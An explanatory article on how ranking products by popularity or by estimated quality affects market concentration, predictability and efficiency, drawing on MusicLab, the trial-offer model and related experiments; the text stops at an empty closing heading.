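# Ranking by Popularity or by Quality: Effects on Market Concentration and Predictability

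## How a ranked market works and how its outcomes are measured

Online shops, app stores and music services show their products in an order, and visitors mostly try what is near the top. Many sites put the best-selling products first, but a site can instead estimate how good each product is and put the best ones first. This choice affects how unequally sales are spread over the products, whether anyone could have forecast the winners, and how often a visitor finds something worth buying. Much of the research on these effects goes back to MusicLab, a website that three researchers at Columbia University ran as an experiment in 2004 and 2005.

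*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a market in which visitors saw a menu of 48 songs by little-known bands. Clicking a title played the song. The visitor rated it from one to five stars, chose whether to download it for free, and returned to the menu. The median visitor played one song and downloaded none, so a song that people passed over on the menu had little chance of success, however good it was.

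A product's position on the page strongly affects whether it gets that one trial. In *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2017) showed people ten science news stories and, for some participants, reshuffled the order each time. Whichever story was at the top drew about 30% of the clicks, compared with 10% if clicks had been spread evenly. This tendency to try products near the top, whatever they are, is called position bias.

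### The trial-offer model

A trial-offer market is one in which a person first tries a product (listens, clicks, reads) and then decides whether to buy, download or recommend it. In the standard model each product i has an appeal aᵢ, which is its pull on someone who knows only its name or appearance, and a quality qᵢ, which is the probability that a person who has tried it goes on to buy it. Each place in the list has a visibility v: how likely people are to try whatever stands there. The site may also display a social signal, meaning information about earlier buyers' choices, such as a download count or a popularity bar. Here the signal is dᵢ, the number of purchases of product i so far. The chance that the next visitor tries product i is then

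P(i) = vᵢ(aᵢ + dᵢ) / Σⱼ vⱼ(aⱼ + dⱼ)

where vᵢ is the visibility of the place in which product i currently stands and the sum runs over all products. After the trial the visitor buys with probability qᵢ. A purchase raises dᵢ by one, and product i becomes a little more likely to attract the next visitor. A trial without a purchase changes nothing, because later visitors never learn of it.

Suppose song X has an appeal of 10, 20 downloads and a position with visibility 0.6, while song Y has an appeal of 30, 10 downloads and a lower position with visibility 0.3. X has a weight of 0.6 × (10 + 20) = 18 and Y a weight of 0.3 × (30 + 10) = 12, so the next visitor tries Y with probability 12/30, or 40%. Swapping the two songs' positions alone raises that probability to 24/33, or 73%.

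Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, fitted this model to the MusicLab records. They estimated appeal and quality from visitors who saw the songs in random order and without download counts, so that neither a song's position nor earlier visitors' downloads could distort the estimates. Maldonado, Van Hentenryck and colleagues (2015), in *Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias*, estimate a song's appeal as its share of all plays and its quality as its downloads divided by its plays. A song with 200 of 5,000 plays and 80 downloads has an estimated appeal of 0.04 and an estimated quality of 0.4.

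The fitted version multiplies appeal by a constant α, giving αaᵢ + dᵢ, and later authors often include α in the appeal. The estimated appeals add up to one, so download counts carry as much total weight as appeal after roughly α downloads. Krumme and colleagues found that α = 900 fitted the experiment that showed the songs in a grid, and α = 200 fitted the one that listed them in a single column sorted by downloads. Each copy of the market collected about 1,000 downloads, so the counts began to outweigh appeal after about a fifth of the downloads in the column and only near the end in the grid.

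The model assumes that popularity affects which items people try but not what they think of them afterwards. Krumme and colleagues based this on their finding that appeal and quality were almost unrelated across the 48 songs (R² = 0.012), which is indirect evidence at best. Abeliuk and colleagues checked the assumption more directly in the science-story experiment. They compared each story's recommendation rate across list positions and ranking rules and found no significant difference for any story. However, the 1,621 participants were spread over ten stories and ten positions, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

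Quality in this sense is a conversion rate averaged over people, not a judgement of merit. A song can have a quality of 0.5 because half the visitors love it and the other half can't stand it, or because every visitor is equally likely to download it or not. The rate also depends on the audience. Among MusicLab visitors who saw no download counts, 29% of plays led to a download in the first experiment and 39% in the second, with the same 48 songs. Recruitment changed between the two experiments, and the share of women among the participants rose from 36% to 74%. The page layout changed as well, so the audience may not account for the whole gap. Downloads were free, so price played no part, and nobody recorded whether people still liked a song a month later. However, songs with higher average star ratings did tend to have higher download rates, with a correlation of 0.87 in the first experiment.

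From here on, quality means the conversion rate. Salganik and colleagues instead defined a song's quality as its market share among people who saw no counts. That share depends on both appeal and conversion, so a catchy title can make up for a middling song. Zhu, Cheung and Xie (2025) also use quality to mean the conversion rate in *Dynamics in Two-Sided Attention Markets*, which extends the model to let creators raise the quality of their work at a cost. The basic model holds quality fixed.

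### Ways to order the list

The usual benchmark is a new random order for each visitor, which gives no product a lasting advantage from its position. Popularity ranking orders products by purchases so far, so a site needs only sales counts. Its weakness is that sales depend on how many people tried a product as well as how many of them liked it. Quality ranking orders products by estimated quality, usually purchases divided by trials, so the site must also record trials.

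Performance ranking is the order that maximises expected purchases from the next visitor, Σᵢ P(i)qᵢ, given appeal, quality, visibility and past sales. Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues proposed it in *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets* (2015). A computer cannot check every order, since 48 songs can be arranged in about 10⁶¹ ways, but they reduced the task to a known assignment problem that computers solve quickly.

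*On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (Van Hentenryck, Abeliuk and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which performance ranking and quality ranking lead to different results. Three products have qualities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 and appeals of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.9, and the three places have visibilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.01. The best product has almost no appeal, so performance ranking puts the product with quality 0.5 on top. This yields 0.463 expected purchases from the first visitor, against 0.458 under quality ranking. Over two visitors, however, quality ranking yields more, with 0.975 expected purchases against 0.946. It makes an early purchase of the best product more likely, and that purchase makes the next visitor more likely to try it.

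A smaller example has only the top two places, with visibilities 0.7 and 0.2, and two products, A with quality 0.8 and B with quality 0.5. Both start with an appeal of 1 and no purchases, so the first visitor has no reason to prefer either except its place. Quality ranking keeps A on top from the start, provided the site knows the qualities. Popularity ranking puts the product with more sales on top, and after a handful of visitors that may well be B.

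### Measuring the outcome

Everything starts from market shares. If product i has dᵢ purchases, its share mᵢ is dᵢ divided by all purchases. Concentration is how far sales gather on a few products, and researchers measure it in two ways. The Gini coefficient adds up the differences in share between all pairs of products:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |mᵢ − mⱼ| / 2S

where S is the number of products. It is 0 when all products sell equally. When one product takes everything it reaches 1 − 1/S, which is close to 1 for a long list but only 0.5 for a market of two. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI, is the sum of the squared shares, Σᵢ mᵢ². Competition authorities usually take shares in percent. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page works out 2,600 points for four firms with 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, and US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The competition-policy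 publication ProMarket (2024) notes that shares from zero to one work as well; the same market then has an HHI of 0.26.

Adding products that nobody buys raises the Gini coefficient but does not change the HHI. Four songs with shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 have a Gini coefficient of 0.25 and an HHI of 0.30. If the site adds four songs that never sell, the Gini coefficient rises to 0.63 and the HHI stays at 0.30.

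To measure predictability, researchers run parallel worlds, which are separate copies of one market that start alike and do not influence each other, and compare how they end. The unpredictability of product i is the average difference in its market share, |mᵢ(w) − mᵢ(w′)|, over all pairs of worlds w and w′. The unpredictability U of the market is the mean over all products. Some of U comes from chance, because small crowds differ a little even when people choose independently. Krumme and colleagues simulated markets without any social signal and got a U of 0.005 after 2,500 plays and about a hundredth of that after 100,000. U also depends on the number of products, since the average share in a market of 48 songs is only 0.021. The formula varies between papers as well. The 2015 paper by Abeliuk and colleagues divides by the square of the number of worlds instead of the number of pairs, which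 roughly halves U.

Krumme and colleagues chose α using the Gini coefficient and U. For the single-column experiment, their simulation gave a Gini coefficient of 0.52 and a U of 0.012, against 0.51 and 0.0127 in the real market. The grid matched less closely, at 0.40 and 0.0072 against 0.35 and 0.008. Because they tuned α to these same figures, the match shows that the model describes MusicLab well but doesn't test it on a new market.

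Efficiency is the expected number of purchases per visitor, Σᵢ P(i)qᵢ. When every visitor tries exactly one product, this equals the share of trials that end in a purchase. Real visitors can try several products, so the two measures can differ. In MusicLab's second experiment, people who saw download counts downloaded more songs per play than those who did not (0.40 against 0.39) but fewer per visitor (1.41 against 1.52), because they played fewer songs.

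The measures can change independently. For example, four songs might compete in two parallel worlds, each with 100 downloads, where the first song has quality 0.25 and the others have 0.5. Efficiency here is downloads per play, and the average number of plays a song needs is its downloads divided by its quality.

| Case | Downloads, world 1 | Downloads, world 2 | Gini | HHI | Unpredictability | Efficiency |
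|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The winner changes | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 10, 30, 20, 40 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| The weak song always wins | 85, 5, 5, 5 | 85, 5, 5, 5 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.27 |
| A strong song always wins | 5, 85, 5, 5 | 5, 85, 5, 5 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.48 |

A market where the same song always wins is perfectly predictable and very concentrated, but neither measure shows whether visitors are well served, because that depends on which song wins.

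Simulations closer to a real site also show that inequality and unpredictability can move in opposite directions. Abeliuk and colleagues ran their 2015 model 400 times with 50 songs and 20,000 plays per run. Outcomes were far more predictable under performance ranking than under popularity ranking, but also more unequal, because most downloads went to one very good song. When they made the best songs the least appealing, performance ranking still produced many more downloads than popularity ranking, but the market became harder to predict because the winner varied from run to run among the four best songs.

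## Ranking by popularity and how an early lead lasts

Popularity ranking puts the best-selling product where people are most likely to try it, so past sales help produce future ones. This feedback loop can start by chance. An early visitor happens to buy one product, and the site moves it up the list, where more people try it and some buy it. Each purchase makes its position more secure, even if most people would have preferred a rival they never tried.

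### The loop in a market of two products

The earlier market of two products, A with quality 0.8 and B with quality 0.5, gives a numerical example of the loop. The two places have visibilities of 0.7 and 0.2, and both products start with an appeal of 1. Only purchases affect later visitors, so we can track purchases alone. Van Hentenryck and colleagues proved that each product's probability of being the next one purchased is proportional to the visibility of its place × its quality × its accumulated popularity (its appeal plus its purchases so far).

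Suppose the site tosses a coin for each visitor to decide the order while sales are tied. The first buyer then has a 62% chance of picking A and a 38% chance of picking B. If the first buyer picks B, the site puts B on top, and B's accumulated popularity rises to 2. B now has a weight of 0.7 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.70 and A has 0.2 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.16, so B has an 81% chance of getting the second purchase. If B gets that one too, its chance of getting the third is 87%. In a parallel world where the first buyer picks A, A has a 92% chance of getting the second purchase.

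B can lose its early lead, because the second buyer may pick A and restore the tie. Summing over the possible sequences of purchases gives about a 78% chance that A never draws level once B has made the first sale. Counted from the start, before any sales, B ends up permanently ahead in about 35% of markets. If this market were run in many parallel worlds, B would therefore finish with nearly all sales in roughly a third of them, and A would in the rest. Every world would be about as concentrated as a market of two can be. Outcomes would also be hard to predict, with shares differing by about 0.45 on average between two worlds. Visitors would be worse off in the worlds where B led, since half of the trials there would end in a purchase, against 80% where A led.

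### When the worse product can keep its lead

When B is on top, its weight for each unit of accumulated popularity is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, while A's is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. B therefore pulls further ahead, even though people who try A are much more likely to buy it. When A is on top, the weights are 0.56 for A and 0.10 for B, so A pulls ahead.

The general condition follows from asking when the leader's share tends to grow. Let the worse product, with quality q, hold the top place, and let the better product, with quality Q, stand second. The two places have visibilities v₁ and v₂, and s is the worse product's share of accumulated popularity. The next purchase goes to the worse product with probability

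v₁qs / (v₁qs + v₂Q(1 − s))

Its share tends to grow when this probability is larger than s. Multiplying out and cancelling leaves v₁q > v₂Q, which is the same as

v₁/v₂ > Q/q

The worse product can keep its lead if the ratio of the visibilities exceeds the ratio of the qualities. In the example, the visibility ratio is 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 and the quality ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, so B can stay on top. If second place had a visibility of 0.5, the visibility ratio would be only 1.4. The weights would then be 0.35 for B and 0.40 for A, and A would eventually catch up. The condition does not depend on the size of the lead or on appeal, but both affect how likely the worse product is to get in front and how long a better one needs to catch it.

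Van Hentenryck and colleagues describe the process as drawing balls from an urn. Each product has balls of its own colour, in proportion to its weight. Each purchase draws one ball and adds more of that colour, 0.35 for B on top and 0.16 for A below it. Over time, the colour that gains more per draw fills nearly the whole urn. *Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias* shows that, in general, if the order never changes, the product with the largest visibility × quality takes the market. A popularity ranking does change, but once it settles, the same result applies to whichever order chance has produced.

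Sales counts without any ranking have a weaker effect. If two products are equally good and equally visible, a purchase of either one adds the same amount to its appeal. An early lead in market share then neither grows nor shrinks on average, and the shares settle at a random level. When both products start with an appeal of 1, every final split is equally likely, including those where one product gets nearly all the sales.

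Long lists make it harder for a bad product to stay on top, because neighbouring places usually differ little in visibility. One simulation in *Popularity Signals* gives the top five places visibilities of 0.80, 0.75, 0.69, 0.62 and 0.58. The first place is only 1.07 times as visible as the second, so a song with quality 0.60 in first place would lose ground to a song with quality 0.68 in second. A good song further down can also climb one place at a time, since at each step it only has to outsell the song just above it. But a leader can stay ahead of songs of about its own quality, so when several songs are close to the best, different ones can win in different worlds. The same researchers simulated 50 markets with 50 songs and a million visitors each. Under popularity ranking, songs of similar quality ended with very different sales from one market to the next. Results varied much less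 under quality ranking.

### The two MusicLab experiments

Salganik and colleagues built MusicLab to run the same market several times with real people. Between October 2004 and March 2005, 14,341 people took part, most of them from Bolt, a website for teenagers and young adults. The researchers ran two consecutive experiments, with 7,149 and 7,192 participants, using the same 48 songs in both.

Each visitor had a 20% chance of entering an independent condition, which showed only band and song names, and a 10% chance of entering each of eight social-influence worlds. People in a social-influence world also saw how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero. About 700 people entered each world and about 1,400 entered the independent condition. The researchers split the independent group at random into two halves, each about the size of a world,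 and repeated this 1,000 times to measure how much two groups differ without social influence.

The songs had to be unknown so that outside fame would not distort the result. Salganik and colleagues drew about 200 bands at random from the paying members of PureVolume, a site where bands posted their music, and dropped those that toured widely or already had many visitors. Of the rest, 51 agreed to take part, and the experiment used 48 songs, the most that fitted legibly on a screen. Neither a student radio DJ nor Bolt's music editor recognised any of them.

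The first experiment showed the songs in a three-column grid, in a random order for each visitor. In the social-influence worlds, each song's download count appeared beside it. Popular songs had no advantage in position, so any effect came from the counts alone. The second experiment used a single column, sorted from most to least downloaded in the social-influence worlds. Some later papers, including those by Abeliuk and colleagues and Van Hentenryck and colleagues, describe only the sorted version, as if MusicLab had always ranked songs by downloads.

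The original paper shows inequality and unpredictability in charts, and Krumme and colleagues give the values as numbers. *Predictability in an 'Unpredictable' Artificial Cultural Market* (Ormerod and Glass, 2009) lists the top song's share of downloads in each world.

| Condition | Gini coefficient | Unpredictability | Top song's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, random order, no counts | 0.25 | 0.005 | 4.9% |
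| Grid, random order, counts shown | 0.35 | 0.008 | 5.4–9.7% |
| Column, random order, no counts | 0.20 | 0.004 | 3.6% |
| Column, sorted by downloads, counts shown | 0.51 | 0.0127 | 12.8–19.3% |

In both experiments, all eight social-influence worlds were more unequal than the independent condition. The average song had a share of 2.1%, so an unpredictability of 0.0127 means that a song's share differed between two sorted worlds by about 60% of the average share. Without counts, it differed by about 20%. Even the sorted worlds were far from a monopoly. The HHI cannot exceed the largest share, which was below 0.17 in seven of the eight, so the HHI in those worlds was below the US threshold of 0.18 for a highly concentrated market.

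Comparing the grid with the column is less reliable than comparing people with and without counts in the same experiment, because the layout and the audience changed along with the sorting. In the independent conditions, where people saw no counts, the column produced slightly less inequality than the grid, which suggests that the new layout and audience did not by themselves make the market more unequal. The sorted worlds combined counts with position, so this experiment can't show how much each contributed.

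Salganik and colleagues then asked how far quality limited success, measuring quality by a song's market share in the independent condition. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could end up almost anywhere. The best songs varied most in market share, and the middling ones varied most in rank. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) found that one song came first in seven of the eight sorted worlds. MusicLab is therefore better evidence that the size of a hit and the order of the songs below it are unpredictable than that the winner is unpredictable.

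### How early the winner appears

Salganik notes on the project's website that all the data are public, so other researchers could follow each world download by download. Ormerod and Glass looked for when the eventual winner became recognisable. They pick the song that is leading when the mean number of downloads per song first exceeds the median by more than 10%, a sign that downloads have begun to concentrate on a few songs.

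In four of the eight sorted worlds, this rule identified the final winner after 42 to 61 of roughly 1,000 downloads, when the leading song had between 7 and 13. In most of the other sorted worlds, the eventual winner was tied for the lead or close behind. The rule never picked the winner outright in the grid, and it failed in both independent conditions. Ormerod and Glass conclude that social influence makes a winner hard to identify before a market opens but easier to identify soon afterwards.

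That fits the feedback loop, but there is little evidence for the rule. They chose the threshold on these same worlds, and when they applied it to two other datasets, it identified the winner in one and the runner-up in the other. It is also unclear how much of the rule's success comes from early luck that lasted. If one song won seven of eight sorted worlds, people probably liked it, and a well-liked song tends to lead early as well as late.

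In the fitted model, an average song's appeal in the sorted column (α = 200) was equivalent to about four downloads. Four early downloads would therefore be enough to double such a song's pull on the next visitor, even before counting the effect of its higher place. In the grid (α = 900), the figure was nearly 19.

Krumme and colleagues also ran the simulated sorted market for 100,000 plays instead of 2,500. The Gini coefficient rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Downloads per 100 plays rose from 39 to 51, which means that the popularity ranking led simulated listeners to better songs as it collected data. But most of the difference between parallel worlds remained, since unpredictability fell only from 0.012 to 0.0083, whereas it fell almost to zero in a market without counts.

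### What happened when the counts were false

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), a study with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts tested more directly whether a false lead can last. They let a MusicLab market build up real download counts, then reversed the ranking in two worlds by swapping the counts of the most and least popular songs, the second most and second least popular, and so on through all 48 songs. Later visitors saw these false counts, and their own downloads added to them.

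For most songs, the false popularity became partly real, because songs moved up the ranking collected more downloads than they otherwise would have and songs moved down collected fewer. The very best songs, however, climbed back towards the top over time, so the reversed order did not hold for the market as a whole. The reversal weakened the link between a song's popularity and how much people liked it. It also reduced total downloads, as expected from the model, because the least liked songs were in the positions where people tried songs most often.

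Van de Rijt reanalysed the same data and came to a more optimistic view. The reversal had swapped the counts of 24 pairs of songs, giving the larger count to the worse song in 20 of them. In all 20, the better song then partly closed the gap. Even the song that had gone from first place to last was catching up. Among the second half of participants, it got 75 downloads in one world and 99 in the other, against 74 and 58 for the song that had taken its place. The experiment ended while the better songs were still recovering, so nobody knows how far they would have recovered.

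Van de Rijt found a similar pattern in the original experiments. For each social-influence world, he compared the ranking of songs by downloads with their ranking in the independent condition, separately for the first and second half of the downloads. In the grid, the average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.78, about as high as in a random sample from the independent condition (0.79). In the sorted column, it rose from 0.57 to 0.66, against 0.75 for a random sample. He takes both results to mean that the correction was nearly complete. That is a fair reading of the grid, but in the sorted column half of the gap remained, and in one of the eight worlds the correlation fell.

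### Why some false leads disappear

In van de Rijt's account, an inferior option can keep its lead only if its share of new choices is at least as large as its share of past ones. The two-product market meets this condition, since B gets 77% of the next purchases when it has 60% of accumulated popularity and the top place. In the experiments van de Rijt reviewed, displayed popularity influenced people, but too weakly to meet the condition. For example, showing people that a petition had over a million signatures instead of fewer than 100 raised the proportion willing to sign from 62% to 67%.

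He then ran his own experiment with 5,068 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Each person made seven choices between two options, such as two wallpapers, two pieces of music or two imaginary election candidates. In each pair, the option that was less popular among people who saw no counts started with about 93% of the displayed choices. The first 100 people picked it about half the time. Its lead then shrank, and the other option ended with a majority in all seven cases.

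These participants always saw both options side by side, however, whereas a ranked list makes some products much harder to find. In a further condition, closer to that situation, each participant could choose only between the options that two randomly selected earlier participants had picked, so if both had picked the same one, there was no choice. The worse option kept its lead in two of the seven cases, the imaginary election and a choice between environmental proposals. Van de Rijt concludes that limited exposure can keep a worse option ahead when imitation alone would not.

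This helps to explain why the two-product example is so much harsher than MusicLab. With only two places and a visibility ratio of 3.5, the lower product gets very few trials. In MusicLab's list of 48 songs, people could scroll down, and each place was only slightly less visible than the one above it. If a shop shows ten products on its first page and customers rarely open the second, visibility may drop steeply between the tenth product and the eleventh. A poor product could then stay on the first page for much longer than it could have kept a high place in MusicLab.

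### What small markets of unknown songs can show

MusicLab's strength is that it assigned visitors to worlds at random. The worlds had the same songs and similar visitors, and every song started with zero downloads, so differences between worlds beyond ordinary sampling noise must come from visitors influencing one another. Knowing more about the songs or the audience would not have removed those differences. With a real music chart, nobody can check what would have happened if other people had arrived first.

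The researchers could not stop people from talking to each other outside the experiment. They excluded participants who said a friend had told them about a particular song or band, or who had heard of the site from one of the bands. Any remaining contact would probably have made the worlds more alike, so the measured unpredictability is, if anything, too low.

The size of the effects is much less certain outside the experiment. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, where advertising, reviews and media coverage add to it and people can discuss what they like. They also expected a longer list of songs to increase inequality and unpredictability, and songs of more similar quality to reduce inequality but increase unpredictability. The two experiments used the same 48 songs, so they did not test the predictions about list length and quality.

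Some features of MusicLab work in the other direction. The bands were unknown, so listeners had little to go on except a name and a download count, whereas a listener who already knows an artist has a reason to scroll past the top of the list. Krumme and colleagues point out that publishers may spend more on advertising books that they expect to be good, which would tie appeal to quality in a way that the experiment avoided.

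New products keep arriving in real markets, while MusicLab offered the same 48 songs throughout. A false lead that would disappear after 100,000 visitors may last for as long as a pop song sells. Van de Rijt himself notes that a temporary distortion can still cause large profits and losses.

A later MusicLab-style experiment found no evidence of social influence, according to *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021). The experiment took place in a computer laboratory under an experimenter's supervision, and the 2021 paper argues that this made participants concentrate in a way that people browsing for music at home do not.

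## Separating the effect of list position from the effect of displayed popularity

A list that sorts products by sales and displays the sales figures, as MusicLab's sorted column did, influences visitors through both each product's position and its sales figure. Designers can vary these separately by sorting by sales and hiding the figures, or by displaying the figures beside products in some other order.

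### Position without counts

Suppose the two-product market still puts the better seller on top but no longer displays sales. Earlier purchases now affect the next visitor only through the order, and both products keep an appeal of 1. While B is on top, the weights stay at 0.35 for B and 0.16 for A, however many units of each have sold. B gets 0.35/(0.35 + 0.16), or about 69%, of purchases, so it tends to stay on top.

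When B leads, each purchase widens its lead by one sale with probability 0.69 and narrows it by one with probability 0.31. The chance that B ever loses a one-sale lead is 0.16/0.35, or 46%, so A never draws level in the other 54% of cases, compared with 78% when visitors see the counts. Measured from the start of the market, B ends up permanently ahead in about 29% of markets, compared with 35% when visitors see the counts.

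Hiding the counts has a larger effect on the leader's share. Without counts, B's share settles at 69% in the markets where it leads and at 15% in those where A leads, whereas with counts the leader ends up with nearly the whole market. Hiding the counts also reduces the average difference in shares between two parallel worlds from about 0.45 to 0.22.

When a site hides its counts, a catchy title also helps a product for as long as the market runs, whereas visible counts eventually outweigh any difference in appeal. With counts hidden, the worse product can keep the top place if v₁/v₂ exceeds Q/q multiplied by the ratio of the better product's appeal to the worse product's.

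Position effects also appear on live sites. In *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems*, Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues (2018) analysed ten million recommendations of related articles, some of them in shuffled order. The top recommendation drew 53% more clicks than it would have without position bias.

### A hundred science stories in five orders

Lerman and Hogg (2014), in *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation*, tested the effect of list position alone. They paid Mechanical Turk workers 12 cents each to look through 100 science stories and recommend those on important topics. Participants saw titles and short summaries, but were not told how many recommendations a story had or how the list was ordered. The analysis covers 1,518 people, after the researchers dropped anyone who had recommended more than 20 stories.

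Participants saw the stories in one of five orders: a new random order, a fixed order, the reverse of that fixed order, a ranking by popularity, or a ranking with the most recently recommended story on top. The popularity and recency orders each ran in two parallel worlds. Results from the random order showed how much people liked each story, and that a story at the top got about five times as much attention as one lower down.

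Under popularity ranking, the order hardly changed after the first 50 or so participants. Among the quarter of stories that people liked best when the order was random, Lerman and Hogg found a correlation of 0.34 between votes in the two popularity-ranked worlds, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Both worlds had the same Gini coefficient, so votes were equally concentrated but on different stories. A popularity ranking can therefore make success both unequal and hard to predict even if nobody sees the vote counts.

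Under the recency order, each new recommendation moved a story to the top and pushed the previous one down, so a story could not keep its position through old votes. Among the best-liked stories, the correlation between worlds was 0.81, and votes were only slightly more concentrated than under random order. Total votes also matched people's tastes better, correlating at about 0.70 with the random-order results, compared with 0.53 and 0.56 under popularity ranking.

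The two-product market gives a similar result. If the most recently bought product always goes on top and counts stay hidden, A gets the next purchase 85% of the time when it is on top and 31% of the time when it is not. A therefore gets 67% of all purchases in every world, close to the 62% it gets under random order.

Although the popularity ranking was a poorer measure of what people liked, it showed readers more of the best-liked stories than ordering by recency did. Under popularity ranking, stories from the best-liked fifth filled at least 40% of the first 20 places for most participants. Most people in the recency condition saw a smaller share, although still more than the 20% expected under random order.

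### Adding the counts

In *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, Hogg and Lerman (2014) then displayed the running number of recommendations beside each story for about 800 new participants. Half saw the fixed order and half the recency order, with two worlds for each. From the random-order data, the researchers estimated how likely people were to see each list position and to recommend each story once they had seen it. They used these estimates to predict how many recommendations a story would get without counts, and compared the predictions with the actual numbers.

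Stories whose displayed counts were in the top quarter of the range got about twice as many recommendations, relative to the prediction, as those in the bottom quarter. The same comparison gave a ratio of three for content and four for position. Hogg and Lerman conclude that counts affect popularity about half as much as content and position do. The estimate is rough because only 165 of about 81,000 story displays showed a count in the top quarter of the range.

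Displaying popularity counts increased inequality in both orders but did not detectably change the correlation between parallel worlds. In the fixed order, the correlation was 0.87 without counts and 0.90 with them. In the recency order, it was 0.78 without counts and 0.63 with them. That drop could easily matter, but two worlds are too few to establish it. Participants who saw counts spent about 20% less time on the task, and their votes matched the stories' underlying appeal about as well as those of participants who didn't.

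One result goes against the trial-offer model's assumption that popularity affects only what people try. Just about a quarter of participants opened any story to read it in full. They recommended 50% of the stories they opened when no counts were shown and 66% when counts were shown. The rate was higher for stories with above-median counts (75%) than for the rest (65%). Krumme and colleagues had found no such effect on downloads in MusicLab. The task may explain the difference, since MusicLab's visitors chose songs for themselves, while these participants picked stories that others might find interesting.

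Hogg and Lerman did not display counts on a list sorted by popularity, a combination that many sites use. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* fills part of this gap. In that experiment, 549 people voted for their favourite pictures of AI-generated hybrid animals in 16 separate worlds. Eight worlds had a list sorted by votes, and four of these displayed the votes. The other eight showed the pictures in a cluster instead of a list, and four of these also displayed the votes.

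According to *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends*, displaying votes raised the Gini coefficient from 0.62 in the sorted list without votes to about 0.70, and raised unpredictability from about 0.016 to 0.026. However, the worlds that displayed votes also showed popular animals in larger pictures, so some of the increase may come from those pictures being easier to notice. Each world had only about 150 votes, and the researchers changed their planned measure of unpredictability to reduce noise.

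### Short lists

Position matters most when people don't look at everything. *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking* (Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues, 2020) studied the opposite case, a choice between just two answers. About 1,800 people on Mechanical Turk worked on questions with objectively correct answers, such as how many dots a picture contained. One group typed in a guess. A second group chose the better of two answers shown in random order. A third group did the same but saw the label "most popular" on the top answer. The researchers assigned that label at random, so it carried no information.

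People chose the top answer 52% of the time without the label and 59% with it. Position alone had a much smaller effect than in the list of 100 stories, presumably because people could easily see both answers. The label was always on the top answer, so this experiment cannot show whether it would have had as large an effect on the lower one.

Burghardt and colleagues fitted a model in which some people choose at random. Of the rest, a fraction p take the top answer regardless of quality, and the others choose whichever answer is closer to their own guess. Let s be the probability that the better answer is the closer one. If the better answer stands second, it still gets most of the votes when (1 − p)s is above one half, or

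s > 1/(2(1 − p))

Above this threshold, a popularity ranking eventually puts the better answer first, but below it, whichever answer leads can keep its lead. The fitted p was 0.05 without the label and 0.21 with it, which raises the threshold from 53% to 63%. If 58% of people would judge one answer better, a popularity ranking without a label should eventually put that answer first, but a ranking with a label might not. In simulations with p = 0.2, worse answers were still in first place after 20,000 votes.

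In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) took screenshots of Reddit's r/popular feed, which shows posts currently drawing attention across the site, and rotated the same ten posts through all ten positions. They hid the upvote and comment counts from some of the 585 participants. Each participant saw three such feeds and chose one to three posts to read from each.

A post in the lower half of the feed had about 40% lower odds of being chosen than the same post at the top. In the raw data, participants chose the top post in 36% of feeds and a post in the lower half in about 23%. Only 27 of the 585 participants named position as a reason for their choices. Neither position nor displayed counts changed how relevant, trustworthy or well made participants found the posts, which supports the trial-offer model's assumption.

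Chan and colleagues found no significant effect of displaying the numbers. The odds of choosing a post fell by 6.6% for each step down the list whether or not the numbers were visible. But the estimated effect of showing the numbers ranged from a 23% decrease to a 63% increase in those odds, so the experiment does not rule out a substantial influence. All ten posts were already popular, and participants knew that the feed showed popular posts, so hiding the numbers did not hide popularity altogether. The researchers also set the order in advance, so participants' choices could not affect it.

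### Bestseller lists in a real market

These experiments mostly had people choose among unfamiliar material at no cost. Sorensen (2006), in *Bestseller Lists and Product Variety*, studied purchases, using weekly US sales of more than 1,200 hardcover novels from 2001 and 2002. Books get on the *New York Times* bestseller list by selling well, so comparing them with other books would not isolate the list's effect on sales. Sorensen instead used a comparison group of 109 books that had sold enough to qualify but were left off because the newspaper surveyed only a sample of shops.

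Sorensen compared 44 books that entered the bestseller list in places 13 to 15 with 75 that should have done so but were left out. In the following week, sales of the listed books fell by 7.6% and sales of the omitted ones by 22.7%. The listed books thus sold about 19% more than they otherwise would have, although the difference was not quite statistically significant. Sorensen also compared each book with its own earlier sales and estimated that one appearance on the list raises first-year sales by about 14% on average. The estimate for debut authors was 57%, but it rests on only eleven books. For well-established authors, the list had no discernible effect.

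Bestseller lists also mix the effects of popularity and position, since shops put listed books on prominent shelves and often discount them. If shelves and discounts caused the increase in sales, it should last as long as a book stays on the list and end when the book drops off. Sorensen found that nearly all of the effect came in the first week, and that dropping off made little difference. This suggests that the list mainly helped by telling people about books they didn't know. Visible popularity probably influences buyers who already know a product much less than it influenced MusicLab's participants, who were choosing among unknown bands.

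Sorensen also found no sign that the extra sales came at the expense of other books. The list seems to have brought in additional buyers, so it could raise the bestsellers' market share without reducing other books' sales.

### Changing one lever at a time

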